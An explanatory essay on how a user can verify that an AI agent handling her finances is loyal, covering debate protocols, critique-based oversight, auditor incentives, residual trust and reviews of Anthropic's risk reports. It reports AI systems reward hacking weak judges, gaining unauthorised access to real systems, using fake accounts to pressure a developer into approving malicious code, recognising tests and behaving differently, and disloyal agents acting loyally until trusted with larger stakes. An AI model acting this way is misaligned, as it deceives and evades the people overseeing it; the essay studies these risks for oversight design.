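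Prover-estimator debate changes the rules so that an auditor doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover breaks its argument into claims, and an estimator gives each claim a probability. The prover must pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find a bad estimate, the estimator wins.

In the loan example, Mara's auditor could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent and the conclusion depends on all of them, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true. The supplier's auditor would have to show that one of the estimates was clearly wrong, but it can't do that if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

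The same reply would also defeat an argument whose 100 claims were all true, even though each estimate would be off by only one percentage point. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities shift slightly. Ten separate tests of an agent, any few of which would be convincing, make a stable argument, but a chain of 100 delicate inferences doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in 2026, after three of them found an error in the main theorem. Some loyal agents would fail because nobody could defend them robustly, but on average a dishonest prover should not win.

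Alternatively, people can judge critiques instead of the original work. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave graduates 64 multiple-choice maths questions. The graduates got 66% right when answering directly, 83% when comparing two people's answers, and 91% when they could also compare two critiques of those answers. Much of the improvement came from the extra work, since a majority vote among five direct answers took about as much effort as comparing critiques and was right 82% of the time.

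When the questions were harder and an AI model, Qwen2.5-72B, supplied the answers, the gains soon stopped. People answering alone got 44% right. They got 69% when they critiqued the model's answers, 70% when they judged its critiques, and 66% when they went one level further. The model itself got 63%, so its critiques helped people match it but not go far beyond it. No one in these experiments was trying to mislead the judge.

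### What happened when people and AI systems judged debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

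The debates raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only somewhat better than a coin toss. When a single copy of Claude argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Mara's usual situation resembles this arrangement, because one AI explains to her why its choice was right.

AI judges had less to gain, because most of them already knew the answers:

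| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. That is encouraging for Mara, who doesn't know what her supplier earns from insurers. But using a small model as referee to save money would be risky.

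*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic is useful. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In some trials, a critic could agree or disagree. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

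In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to prove a rule, but Mara's auditors could run the same test on agents whose loyalty is already known. She may also not need a long debate, because a single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

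A contest can also shape an agent during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge read only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that gained whatever reward the model lost prevented this for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

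However, the critic also misled the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think critics will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

Evidence also suggests that contests get harder to judge as the contestants improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger, though debate did best for a given gap in ability between that system and its overseer.

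### Narrowing a dispute about loyalty

Mara can settle some disputes about loyalty by checking a fact. A certificate could not show that her agent's list of insurers was complete, but a rival auditor can show that it wasn't by producing one better quote. Mara can then ask the insurer whether the quote is real.

Other disagreements end in a question that Mara can answer better than anyone. Two auditors might disagree about a loan with a low interest rate and a heavy penalty for late payment. One says the penalty doesn't matter because Mara always pays on time, and the other replies that she paid late twice last year, which she can confirm or deny. An auditor who wanted to win had a reason to raise the problem, so Mara didn't have to foresee it and write a rule about it.

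A dispute is less useful when settling it requires a forecast. If the best loan depends on whether interest rates will rise, the auditors can narrow their disagreement to that question, but Mara can't answer it. She could at least learn that the choice was a gamble and that her agent had presented it as safe.

The most serious difficulty is that an agent can be disloyal without making any choice that anyone could prove wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly found that a model tested on scientific reasoning can reach the answer by an error-free numerical search that avoids the analysis the problem was supposed to test. Only about 42% of the solutions flagged by a checker that looks for wrong steps were shortcuts of this kind.

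Suppose that 20 customers each have two equally good policies to choose from, and the agent recommends the sponsor's policy to all of them. The agent can defend each recommendation, so an auditor who attacks them one at a time will lose each time. But if the agent had been indifferent, the chance of this pattern would be about one in a million. The auditors should therefore argue about the pattern, which the referee can check by counting. They need many customers' records to do this, and someone with the legal power to obtain them.

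### When the referee is easy to persuade

If the final point calls for judgement, the more persuasive auditor might win instead of the honest one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared how well AI systems and people changed participants' minds about British policy issues. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

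The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI system limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them.

These participants heard only one side, on issues with no agreed right answer. The experiments therefore show that AI can sway a referee, but they don't show that a false argument would beat a true one when an equally capable opponent replies. The danger for Mara is that her supplier can afford a much better advocate than her own auditor. A rule could require both sides to use the same model, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues. Short word limits should also help, although they leave an honest auditor less room to explain something complicated.

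Auditors can mislead by choosing which facts to mention, so checking their facts is not enough. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a persuasive chatbot and found that 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy threshold. An opponent can supply the facts that such an advocate leaves out, but a fact-checker would not.

When AI judges discuss a debate among themselves, they also do not reliably move toward the right answer. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge alone in holding the right answer switched 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge alone in holding the wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas.

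A referee who is often wrong also makes false accusations profitable. Suppose that an auditor who challenges an agent wins a reward r if the referee agrees and loses a deposit s if not, and that the referee sides with the truth with probability q. An honest challenge pays on average if qr > (1 − q)s, and a false one loses money if (1 − q)r < qs. Both are true only if

(1 − q)/q < s/r < q/(1 − q).

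If the referee is right 99% of the time, any deposit from 1% of the reward to 99 times the reward works. At 57.6%, the accuracy of people after the debates above, the deposit has to be between 74% and 136% of the reward. At 50%, no deposit works. Even at 57.6% accuracy, an honest auditor whose deposit equals the reward would gain an average of only about 15% of the reward, before paying for the investigation. Better narrowing therefore protects loyal agents from false accusations and makes honest auditing more profitable.

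Making the referee another AI system doesn't solve this unless the final point is easy to check. Otherwise the regress would continue.

### Who keeps looking when there is little to find?

A contest also needs auditors who keep investigating when most agents are loyal. Suppose an investigation costs $100 and catches a disloyal agent 70% of the time. If 10% of agents are disloyal, 7% of investigations find one, so the bounty must be at least $1,429 to cover the cost. If only 1% are disloyal, it must be at least $14,286.

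So a contest can undermine its own success. In general, investigating pays only while the share of disloyal agents is above

c/(dB),

where c is the cost of an investigation, d is the chance that it exposes a disloyal agent and B is the bounty. With a bounty of $10,000, auditors would stop looking once the share fell below about 1.4%. Suppliers who noticed could start steering again, until looking became profitable. A larger bounty lowers this level but can't bring it to zero.

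Blockchain designers call this the verifier's dilemma. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) describes systems that accept each batch of transactions unless somebody proves an error, usually within seven days. A successful challenger receives half the deposit of whoever made the error. If there are never any errors, nobody earns anything by checking, but if nobody checks, theft becomes attractive. Some people check anyway because they use the system heavily. A large employer or a consumer organisation might do the same for Mara's agent.

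One remedy is to require random checks, like the back-checks in Gujarat. Suppose a supplier gains $10 million by steering when nobody checks, and loses a $1 million deposit when somebody does. Deterring it would require checking about 91% of the time. If it stood to lose $90 million, checking 10% of the time would be enough.

Another approach is to plant faults, as with secret tests of a monitor. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, a system that forces a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to those who report it. If each check costs $100, the jackpot would have to be at least $100,000 to cover the cost of checking, even if checkers never missed a planted fault. If the operator planted a fault in one task in 20, $2,000 would be enough. Smaller, more frequent prizes suit auditors who can't afford to wait long for a payout.

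Landis warns that if only certain participants make deliberate mistakes, checkers may examine only their work. The operator could instead hide rewards, such as a code buried in an agent's records, that a proper search would find even when there are no problems to report. Finding the code would show that an auditor had opened the records, but not that it had thought about them. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) mentions "attention games", which can punish verifiers who don't take part but have the same limitation.

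### Paying for reports that nobody can judge

Sometimes no referee can decide who is right, even after the auditors have narrowed their dispute. For such cases, economists have designed payments that depend on how one person's report relates to other people's. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004), each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a reward.

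If 30% of a large group of auditors call an agent disloyal, when the average prediction was that 15% would, each auditor who called it disloyal scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. Each auditor who called it loyal scores ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Honesty raises an auditor's expected score because an auditor who has seen signs of disloyalty has reason to think that others have seen them too, and so expects "disloyal" to be a more common answer than the rest of the group expects. The argument requires many auditors who start with similar beliefs and expect each other to be honest.

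*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied a related method, peer prediction, to language models. The method scores a model by how much its answer helps another system, the "expert", predict other models' answers. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. In the study's tests, the method was effective and resisted deception.

But these methods reward informative agreement, and auditors can agree on something other than the truth. The simplest version rewards auditors for giving the same verdict, so they could all say "loyal" every time. A better version subtracts from the reward the rate at which their verdicts on different agents match, so always giving the same answer earns nothing.

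Suppose that half the agents are disloyal, and that two honest auditors are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree on 68% of agents, and their verdicts on different agents match 50% of the time, so they score the difference, 18 points. Now suppose they arrange in advance to call an agent disloyal if its supplier's name begins with a letter from A to M, as half the suppliers' names do. They agree on every agent, and their verdicts on different agents still match 50% of the time, so they score 50 points without inspecting anything.

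AI auditors might do this without arranging it, because models with similar training could settle on the same irrelevant clue, such as a supplier's name. Paying them partly for their accuracy on planted agents would help, because the supplier's name would not predict which of those agents were disloyal. The auditors would have to look for disloyalty to earn that part of their pay, though Mara would again depend on whoever planted the agents.

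## Accepting trust that cannot be verified

Residual trust is a user's reliance on whatever remains unchecked after every check she can get or afford. For Mara, that may be the tester who plants disloyal agents, the author of a specification, or the verifier itself. She can't remove this trust, but she can ask what reasons she has for it and limit what she could lose if it is misplaced.

### Trust and reliance

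The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. They relied on his habits, so if he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In Baier's account, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill and leaving yourself open to harm from them.

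Mara relies on the small program that enforces her spending limit, but she doesn't trust it, because it has no goodwill to count on. It is unclear whether her agent has goodwill. If it doesn't, she relies on the agent and trusts the people who trained it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set this question aside because they think an AI system's effects matter more than whether it really holds beliefs. They would base trust on competence, falsifiability and good intellectual conduct, which people can verify. That is sensible advice for anyone who can check these properties, but Mara still needs residual trust for whatever she can't verify.

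Baier also proposed a moral test, under which a trusting relationship is sound only if it would survive each side learning what the other depends on. If Mara's supplier depends on her never finding out about its commissions, the relationship fails the test, and she can see why without understanding insurance.

The political scientist Russell Hardin held that we trust people when we believe it is in their interest to take our interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest" and did not think trust required goodwill. Suppose steering Mara earns her supplier $300 a year, while keeping her as a customer is worth $2,000. The supplier has a reason to be loyal only if steering carries at least a 15% chance each year of losing her. If one victim in a hundred notices and leaves, the supplier expects to lose only $20. Its interest in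 keeping her therefore protects her when she buys coffee, but not when she buys insurance, unless someone else is likely to expose the steering.

More checking would not remove the need for trust either. Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that audits and guarantees must rest on trust in somebody. She also warned that heavy auditing can lead professionals to pursue the auditors' targets instead of serving the public. She wanted people to place their trust well, which may mean trusting some parties less. By this standard, a certificate helps Mara if she has better reasons to trust the verifier than the supplier.

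### What every check leaves unchecked

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued more generally in *On Certainty*, notes he wrote shortly before he died in 1951, that any test takes something for granted. A historian checking a story about Napoleon does not also check whether all the records of Napoleon are forgeries. Wittgenstein compared these fixed assumptions to the hinges that let a door turn.

This counts against the first claim in the argument for the regress, that Mara may rely on something only if something else supports it. Nobody could meet that demand, even for simple arithmetic. But it doesn't follow that she may leave her agent unchecked. Wittgenstein wrote that our practices are possible only if we trust something, and added that he had not said "can trust something". He was describing how people inquire, and wasn't giving them permission to trust whatever they like.

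Crispin Wright later argued that a person may take an assumption for granted if their inquiry depends on it, they have no sufficient reason to think it false, and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. The assumption that the agent is loyal fails the third condition, because a bank's record of commissions is much firmer evidence than the agent's own recommendations. The assumption that banks have not forged all their records probably meets all three conditions.

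Better AI could weaken even that assumption. Strulovici points out that a video of a crime can be examined any number of times, but if it is a deepfake, examining it again won't help. If agents can fabricate convincing records, Mara will have to rely more on the people and institutions that keep the originals.

### Does somebody have to care about the truth?

Strulovici's doping example showed that verification can fail without bribery if the evidence runs out. The 2020 paper it comes from is about non-ethical investigators, whose goals do not depend on the truth, such as a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Strulovici proves that if such investigators work one after another with limited evidence, and the truth never emerges by itself, no system of rewards and fines can make them reveal anything. Hurwicz had thought that his incorruptible "intervenors"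 were helpful but unnecessary.

Even a small chance that one investigator is ethical can deter the others from lying. Suppose a laboratory could gain $1,000 by lying about a blood sample, and there is a 5% chance that the next laboratory cares about the truth and will test the second sample honestly. Otherwise, the second report is unrelated to the facts and gives the first laboratory no reason to prefer honesty or lying. The 5% chance is enough to deter the first laboratory if being contradicted would cost it more than $20,000.

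However, the first laboratory must believe in that 5%. If everyone considers an honest laboratory corrupt, it can't keep others honest, because nobody treats its findings as evidence. A corrupt laboratory with a good reputation can keep earlier ones honest even while it lies. So when people lose faith in investigators, the investigators may have less reason to be honest.

If the investigators are AI systems, developers would have to train them to care about the truth. Strulovici suggests that professional oaths may encourage this in people. Anthropic attempts something similar with the constitution for its Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage from it saying that Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

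But unlike people, many AI systems may be copies of one another. If each of 100 independently chosen people has a 1% chance of being incorruptible, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. With 100 copies of one model, the chance is still about 1%, because the copies share the same motives. A developer that managed to build one honest verifier could copy it for everybody, but would have difficulty knowing that it had succeeded. Strulovici notes that ethical people can be hard to distinguish from those who merely behave like them, and a capable model could be harder still.

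Mara needs ethical verifiers most when a verifier examines something that nobody can examine again, such as an unrecorded private conversation with an insurer. She does not need them for tests that anyone can repeat.

### When to stop buying checks

Since Mara can't eliminate residual trust, she has to decide how much to accept. A check is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it averts. Let π be the chance that her agent is disloyal, H the yearly loss if it is, and mₖ the chance that k checks all miss the disloyalty. She should buy the next check, at price c, only if

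c < πH(mₖ − mₖ₊₁).

For Mara, πH is $100. Her first check misses 30% of disloyal agents, so it averts $70 a year. The value of further checks depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The table assumes that no check flags a loyal agent, and its last column uses the correlation of 0.391 measured among Kohli's nine AI judges.

| Check | Loss averted per year if errors are independent | Loss averted per year at the measured correlation |
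|---|---|---|
| First | $70.00 | $70.00 |
| Second | $21.00 | $12.79 |
| Third | $6.30 | $5.27 |
| Fourth | $1.89 | $2.86 |

At $15 a year, a second check is worth buying if its errors are independent of the first's, but not if they are as correlated as measured. If the price fell to $2, Mara should buy three independent checks or at least four correlated ones. A fourth correlated check is worth more than a fourth independent one because the three correlated checks before it leave more disloyal agents to catch.

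These calculations rely on numbers that Mara can't verify. If the chance of disloyalty were 12% instead of 10%, even the correlated second check would be worth slightly more than $15. But if she buys that check when the chance is really 10%, she wastes only about $2 a year, and if she refuses an independent one, she loses $6. She could hire another expert to estimate the chance, and then someone to check that expert, but the better estimates would soon cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

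Stopping after one check leaves an expected loss of $30 a year. Mara can accept this without believing that her agent is loyal, as long as she judges that the agent is worth having despite that loss and that further checks would cost more than they saved. She also has to be willing to act on a warning, because the check prevents no loss if she would keep the agent regardless of the result.

The rule works well for losses she could absorb. If a disloyal agent could make her lose the house, the average loss would understate the danger, and she would have good reason to pay more for checks or to keep the agent from making the decision.

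### Reducing what the agent could cost

Mara can also lower H, the amount at stake. Cutting it from $1,000 to $400 would reduce her expected loss after one check from $30 to $12. That saves $18, more than the second check would at the measured correlation. The second check would also become less valuable, averting only about $5.

A spending limit is the simplest way to do this. If Mara would notice overpaying by more than 10%, an agent that can spend $2,000 a year without her approval can cost her about $200 on those purchases. But a spending limit does not stop the agent from recommending a bad loan for her to sign.

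It helps to choose a loan she can switch out of without a penalty. Suppose a five-year loan costs her $500 a year too much. She loses $2,500 if she is locked in or if nobody compares her loan with others, but only about $500 if someone makes that comparison after a year and she can switch freely.

Splitting her affairs between agents may help less than she expects. If agents from two suppliers each handle half the money at stake, and each has an independent 10% chance of being disloyal, her expected loss stays the same. She is less likely to lose the full $1,000 (1% instead of 10%) but more likely to lose something (19% instead of 10%). Splitting a single task would be better. One agent could collect insurance quotes and give her the list, and another could rank them. The second agent could still rank them badly, but could no longer hide a cheap policy.

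Being able to switch agents also limits losses, and it strengthens the interest Hardin described. If switching would take Mara $200 worth of time, her supplier can overcharge her by up to that amount before she gains by leaving. Rules that let her take her records and preferences elsewhere would reduce the amount.

An agent that has to ask permission for everything saves Mara little time. But limits don't require her to judge the agent's reasoning, so they could still work with a far more capable agent. Somebody has to make sure that the limits exist, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

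Human approval can also fail. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was being tested by the UK AI Security Institute when it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. If Mara's agent needs her approval to exceed a limit, it may be able to talk her into approving. She would be safer with a delay before any increase took effect, or a limit that the agent could not ask her to change.

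### What a good record is worth

People usually come to trust someone by watching how they behave. If a competent checker has examined 300 of an agent's choices of one kind and found none disloyal, Mara can be fairly confident that the agent is disloyal in fewer than 1% of such choices. But this record applies to other kinds of choice only if the agent behaves the same way in them.

A disloyal agent has a reason not to steer small purchases. Suppose the supplier would earn $3 by steering a small purchase and $3,000 by steering Mara's mortgage, and would lose the mortgage if she caught it steering the small purchase. Steering the small purchase isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is more than 0.1%. A patient agent would therefore act loyally until its record persuaded Mara to let it choose her mortgage.

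She should concentrate her checks on the decisions where a disloyal agent would gain most. If a disloyal agent could cost her $20,000 on a mortgage, a check that catches 70% of such agents prevents an expected loss of $1,400, no matter how well the agent has behaved until then.

#### When AI agents stop checking each other

AI verifiers may relax too early for the same reason people do. Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured this with a survival game. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password, and each knew the answer to one puzzle. An agent could pay a coin to check another's puzzle or could volunteer a password. The right password freed every surviving agent, and a wrong one killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered, the game eliminated an agent at random.

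Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version that had no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a consistently reliable partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
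| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%, which was usually sensible. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust its partner, did worst in every scenario where the partner sometimes failed. Almost all of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered, not because it trusted a wrong answer.

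When the partner failed twice after three reliable games, the Claude models increased their checks again. They rechecked the whole team, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to focus on the partner that had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures far apart, about the same as with no history.

A disloyal agent could exploit both habits by behaving well at first and then steering only occasionally. The scripted partner didn't use this strategy, and each game had similar stakes, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would work. But if a verifier that catches 70% of the disloyal agents it inspects skips three inspections in four, it catches only 17.5% of disloyal agents overall, and Mara's expected loss rises from $30 to $82.50.

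One remedy is to use verifiers with no memory of the agent, since the versions without memory kept checking. This would also make collusion harder. But the verifier would lose useful evidence of past failures, so someone else should keep that record and decide how often to inspect.

#### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that can tell a test from a real purchase doesn't have to be patient, because it can behave loyally in tests and steer the rest of the time. Suppose there are 20 tests, and each has a 20% chance of exposing a disloyal agent that doesn't recognise the test. A disloyal agent that recognised none of them would pass all 20 about 1% of the time. If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, it would pass all 20 about 67% of the time. A clean record would then lower the chance that Mara's agent is disloyal only from 10% to about 7%.

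Recent models often recognise tests. cheema reports that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. The rate for three earlier models was 32–36%. These figures don't mean that the model misbehaved or would have misbehaved elsewhere. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

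Even experts with direct access disagree about how to read good results. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that when developers publish results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

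Records of real decisions avoid this problem if they are complete. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

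This larger search is reassuring, but it relied on a Claude model to review the behaviour of Claude models, and users cannot repeat it. The episode does suggest that a request from an outside verifier can be useful before the verifier has found anything, because it makes the developer look again.

### A verifier that reported its own limits

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, which is a different problem from a supplier steering customers. The review is still a good example of a verifier explaining what it could not establish.

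In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

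Jurkovic and colleagues were also open about the conditions of their review. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

This is more useful than a certificate, because readers can see from it when to reconsider. If limited capabilities are the main reason for thinking the risk is low, each more capable model needs a new assessment, even if the previous model behaved perfectly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of the same uncertainty. It lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their behaviour could change suddenly with scale. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but a reader worried about Claude's honesty could not treat that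 review as independent.

METR later had much more access when it separately assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But the greater access had let it question part of the company's account, and it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

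Readers, however, could check less of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic has reasons to redact evidence, because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess.

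So a reader who trusts METR more than Anthropic has gained something, but she still has to trust METR, as O'Neill would have expected. Cotra argues that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and outsiders can't improve judgements they can't examine. Letting a second evaluator with different funding see the redacted evidence would partly remedy this. Its agreement would count for more if it had reached its own conclusion before reading METR's.

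### A small loss for each of a billion users

Mara may be right to accept an expected loss of $30 a year, but a billion people in her position would have a combined expected loss of $30 billion a year. If they all used the same agent and the same verifier, they would also all lose money at the same time. Each year, there would be a 97% chance that nobody lost anything and a 3% chance that they lost $1 trillion in total.

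The stopping rule makes this worse because each user counts only her own losses. Mara reasonably refuses to pay $15 for a second check that would save her $12.79. No single user has a reason to pay for a $50 million test of the supplier's agent either, but if that test gave every user the same protection, it would be worthwhile for any supplier with more than about four million users. For a billion users, it would avert almost $13 billion in losses.

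Some harms would not show up in individual accounts. Suppose that one morning a supplier's agents moved $500 of each user's savings out of the same group of banks. Each user would still have her money and could move it back, but the banks would face withdrawals of $500 billion. A disloyal agent might be waiting for a high-stakes opportunity like this, and neither Mara's spending limit nor her agent's record would reveal that.

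Users could pool their checks. Split among a billion people, the $50 million test would cost five cents each, which a regulator could collect through a levy on suppliers. Mara could then reasonably stop after one check of her own because the regulator would be responsible for the shared risk, but she would be relying on it to do its job.

Regulators could also limit how much damage a supplier can do, as Mara does for her agent. They could cap how much money one supplier's agents may move out of a bank in a day, or require suppliers to release new versions to a small group of users first. Spreading users across ten suppliers would reduce the most that any one supplier could take, but it would give little protection against a fault in an underlying model that all ten shared.

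Steady steering is easier to spot in a supplier's records when they cover many recommendations. Across ten million insurance recommendations, a rise in one insurer's share from 10% to 10.1% would be about ten times the usual random variation. A supplier with a billion users also has more to lose from exposure, if those users can switch to another supplier.

These replies are convincing for steering that continues long enough to leave a pattern, but weaker for a single coordinated act, because the first clear evidence might be the damage itself. In July, METR thought the risk of catastrophe was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, and that reason becomes weaker as models improve. Mara can accept a risk to her own savings, but not on behalf of everyone else whose bank might fail. Somebody answerable to them has to decide how much money and authority one supplier's agents may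 control.
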